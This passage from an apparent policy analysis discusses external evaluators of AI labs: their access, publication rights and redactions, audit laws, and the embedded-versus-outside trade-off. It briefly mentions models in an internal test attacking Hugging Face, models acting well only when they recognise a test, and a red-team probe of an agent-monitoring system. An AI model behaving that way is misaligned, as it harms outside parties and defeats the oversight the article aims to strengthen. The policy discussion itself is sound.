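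Access is also of little use to a team too small to use it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The Hugging Face investigation suggests that he is right about the volume. Six people reading 100 items each a day would have needed 117 working days to read the agents' 70,000 messages and files. The investigators had six days on site and could not query the model involved. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, and one of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' output as often wrong or overconfident. If evaluators have to rely on AI to read the record, they are likely to miss some of what the developer's own AI monitors missed.

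### What evaluators may publish

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared reports would leak trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Another said the problem recurs because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to how dangerous its models are.

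Under the terms Anthropic announced that week, it cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these in public as long as it does not reveal what they cover. SecureBio, in the first tier, still needs permission to publish, though Anthropic says it will consider widening those rights after the current review. When a developer has a right of approval, its bias can affect the report even if it censors nothing, because an evaluator who expects a refusal may soften her wording in advance.

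According to UA.News, the new terms allow redactions of customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. This is much narrower than the right Anthropic had to redact *any* non-public information from METR's report on the pace of research. That project began in August, so it may have run on older terms. METR's next reports will be a better test of whether the new categories stay narrow.

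OpenAI used to approve its assessors' publications in advance. Its agreement with Apollo is better in one respect, because OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because the finding is unfavourable. This rule is hard to enforce because most unfavourable findings about an unreleased model rest on confidential evidence. A company could nearly always cite confidentiality when asking for a removal, and might do so sincerely.

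Someone who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report could judge the redactions. METR did this for Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It received the unredacted report and discussed in its published review what Anthropic had removed from the public version. Transluce will give its full findings on OpenAI to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also raise disputes about access or redactions there. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of the organisation under review, so a regulator would be a better judge.

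Two other restrictions could keep important findings from being published at all. The first bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but if employees' accounts are the only evidence of a problem, OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish them. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

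Transluce faces a stricter limit. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can publish nothing about it. The models that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so the pilot might uncover a similar danger that is reported to OpenAI's board but never to the public. A public report from Transluce that describes no problems will therefore be no evidence about OpenAI's internal-only models.

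*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. This delay is sensible for a flaw that criminals could use, but makes less sense for a finding that a developer's argument is poor, which nobody can exploit. A fixed deadline would give the company time to repair real vulnerabilities while preventing it from delaying a report until a newer model has made the report irrelevant.

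### What the law requires

Kalkar and colleagues summarise the American laws and bills, most of which use the term *independent verification organisation* for a body that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria.

| Measure | Must developers undergo outside evaluation? | Who decides which evaluators qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Yes, if they sign the code, with some exceptions | The code asks for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" |
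| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large developers every year from 2028 | The developer hires an independent third party |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not under SB 813 | A state agency designates verifiers; AB 1405 makes auditors register by 2029 |
| FRONTIER AI Act (federal bill) | Yes, large developers every six months | Verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce |
| White House accord | Companies pledged it, but nobody can enforce it | The company |

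Illinois has the strongest duty on this list that is already law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes its requirement that a large developer "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance. The word "retain" suggests the usual commercial arrangement, where the company picks and pays the auditor. Illinois has thus made auditing compulsory but kept the conflict of interest that spoiled the pollution audits in Gujarat. The law also requires developers to publish their approach to using third parties, so outsiders can at least see what a company intends to do.

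An auditor under the Illinois law checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework. The auditor may therefore have no occasion to challenge the framework itself, though Longino thinks critics must be able to do so.

California's SB 813 lets organisations earn a state designation as evaluators by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. The first designations are due by 2028, but no developer has to use a designated evaluator. The designation could still matter if insurers or large customers came to demand it, but otherwise a developer that disliked the designated evaluators could do without one.

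A state that combined the two laws would require audits by approved auditors, which is roughly what the federal bill proposes. A separate federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the government's AI testing institute license most of the verifiers. Licensing gives a government some influence over who evaluates. The White House removed the institute's head in April, and an institute under that kind of political pressure might license evaluators who were lenient, or who were harsh towards a particular company.

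Connecticut has gone further than most states in choosing evaluators. Its pilot programme lets the state select up to five verification organisations, which will assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Virginia has only asked a commission to study whether such organisations would work, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence.

As Kalkar and colleagues describe them, none of these measures pays evaluators from a common fund or assigns them to developers at random. The EU code requires developers that sign it to ensure that independent outsiders conduct evaluations, but leaves the developers to find them. The White House accord gives companies even more discretion, since each can partner with any auditor or evaluator it likes.

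### Deep access and its costs

Keeping evaluators away from developers would make them independent, but they would miss a great deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before anyone outside can use it. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it runs a model. And a model may recognise a standard test from outside and behave well for that reason.

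There is a little direct evidence that access helps evaluators find new problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that this uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities, one of the few cases where an outsider clearly found something the developer's team had missed. They also think on-site work can be safer for the developer, because evaluators can use sensitive systems under physical security instead of over a remote connection.

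Their recommendations go well beyond what OpenAI has agreed to. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refused a request would have to explain why. Assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer would make a senior employee responsible for its response and would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt. The public could then compare those plans with the next report, which would make uptake much easier to measure.

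In exchange for access, embedded evaluators lose some of their distance from the company. They eat lunch with the people whose work they judge, learn their vocabulary and may come to regard the company's problems as their own. Kalkar and colleagues worry about a wider kind of capture, arguing that if embedded assessment on developers' terms becomes normal, people will come to think evaluation exists mainly to serve developers. Nobody has measured whether embedded AI evaluators grow more lenient over time, but the study of factory inspectors described earlier found fewer reported violations when an auditor returned. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the long-standing practice of placing resident government examiners in large banks. Krell points out that banks get teams of examiners whose members rotate. A bank also cannot ask its examiners to leave, whereas Anthropic's arrangement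 is voluntary.

Cooling-off periods, which bar evaluators from taking certain jobs for a time, can protect security or independence, but each purpose requires a different ban. Charnock and colleagues suggest them partly to protect intellectual property, for example by stopping an evaluator from taking one company's secrets to a rival. To protect independence, the ban must cover jobs at the company she has just evaluated, since the hope of being hired there might make her lenient. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. A developer has its own reasons to stop evaluators from joining a rival, but an evaluator's employer may have to insist that she not join the developer.

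Charnock and colleagues also note that developers may fear what embedded evaluators will uncover, because a court could compel its disclosure. The fear is realistic for OpenAI, which California's attorney general is suing over what he says were 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company facing such a lawsuit has a reason to limit what evaluators ask and write down, even if its safety staff would welcome a wider investigation. Clear rules about who owns the notes and when a court can obtain them would reduce this incentive, though perhaps not by much.

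How much independence is worth giving up for access depends on how much it affects what gets reported. Suppose an embedded evaluator finds a serious flaw 80% of the time, and that redactions, loyalty or worries about future access allow only 60% of such findings to reach the public. An outsider with ordinary access finds the flaw 30% of the time and always reports it. The public then learns of the flaw from the embedded evaluator with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so she is more useful despite the restrictions. She stops being more useful if fewer than 37.5% of her findings get out. With both at work, and if their results are independent, the chance is

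1 − (1 − 0.48)(1 − 0.3) = 0.64

The calculation counts only what the public learns. The developer hears about every flaw the embedded evaluator finds and may fix it quietly. This is a further argument for access, but it also shows why a developer should not be able to offer embedded assessment in place of outside testing.

Uninvited evaluators are best placed to complement an embedded team, because the developer doesn't choose them, pay them, brief them or edit their reports. But they have the least access, and they take legal risks that invited evaluators avoid, since trying to break a model can violate its terms of use and, in some cases, laws against hacking. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which would protect people who test AI systems in good faith, provided that they follow established good practice. Without that condition, a criminal caught attacking a model could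 claim to be a researcher. A legislature or an independent standards body would have to define good practice, because developers acting alone could write rules that excluded their most troublesome critics.
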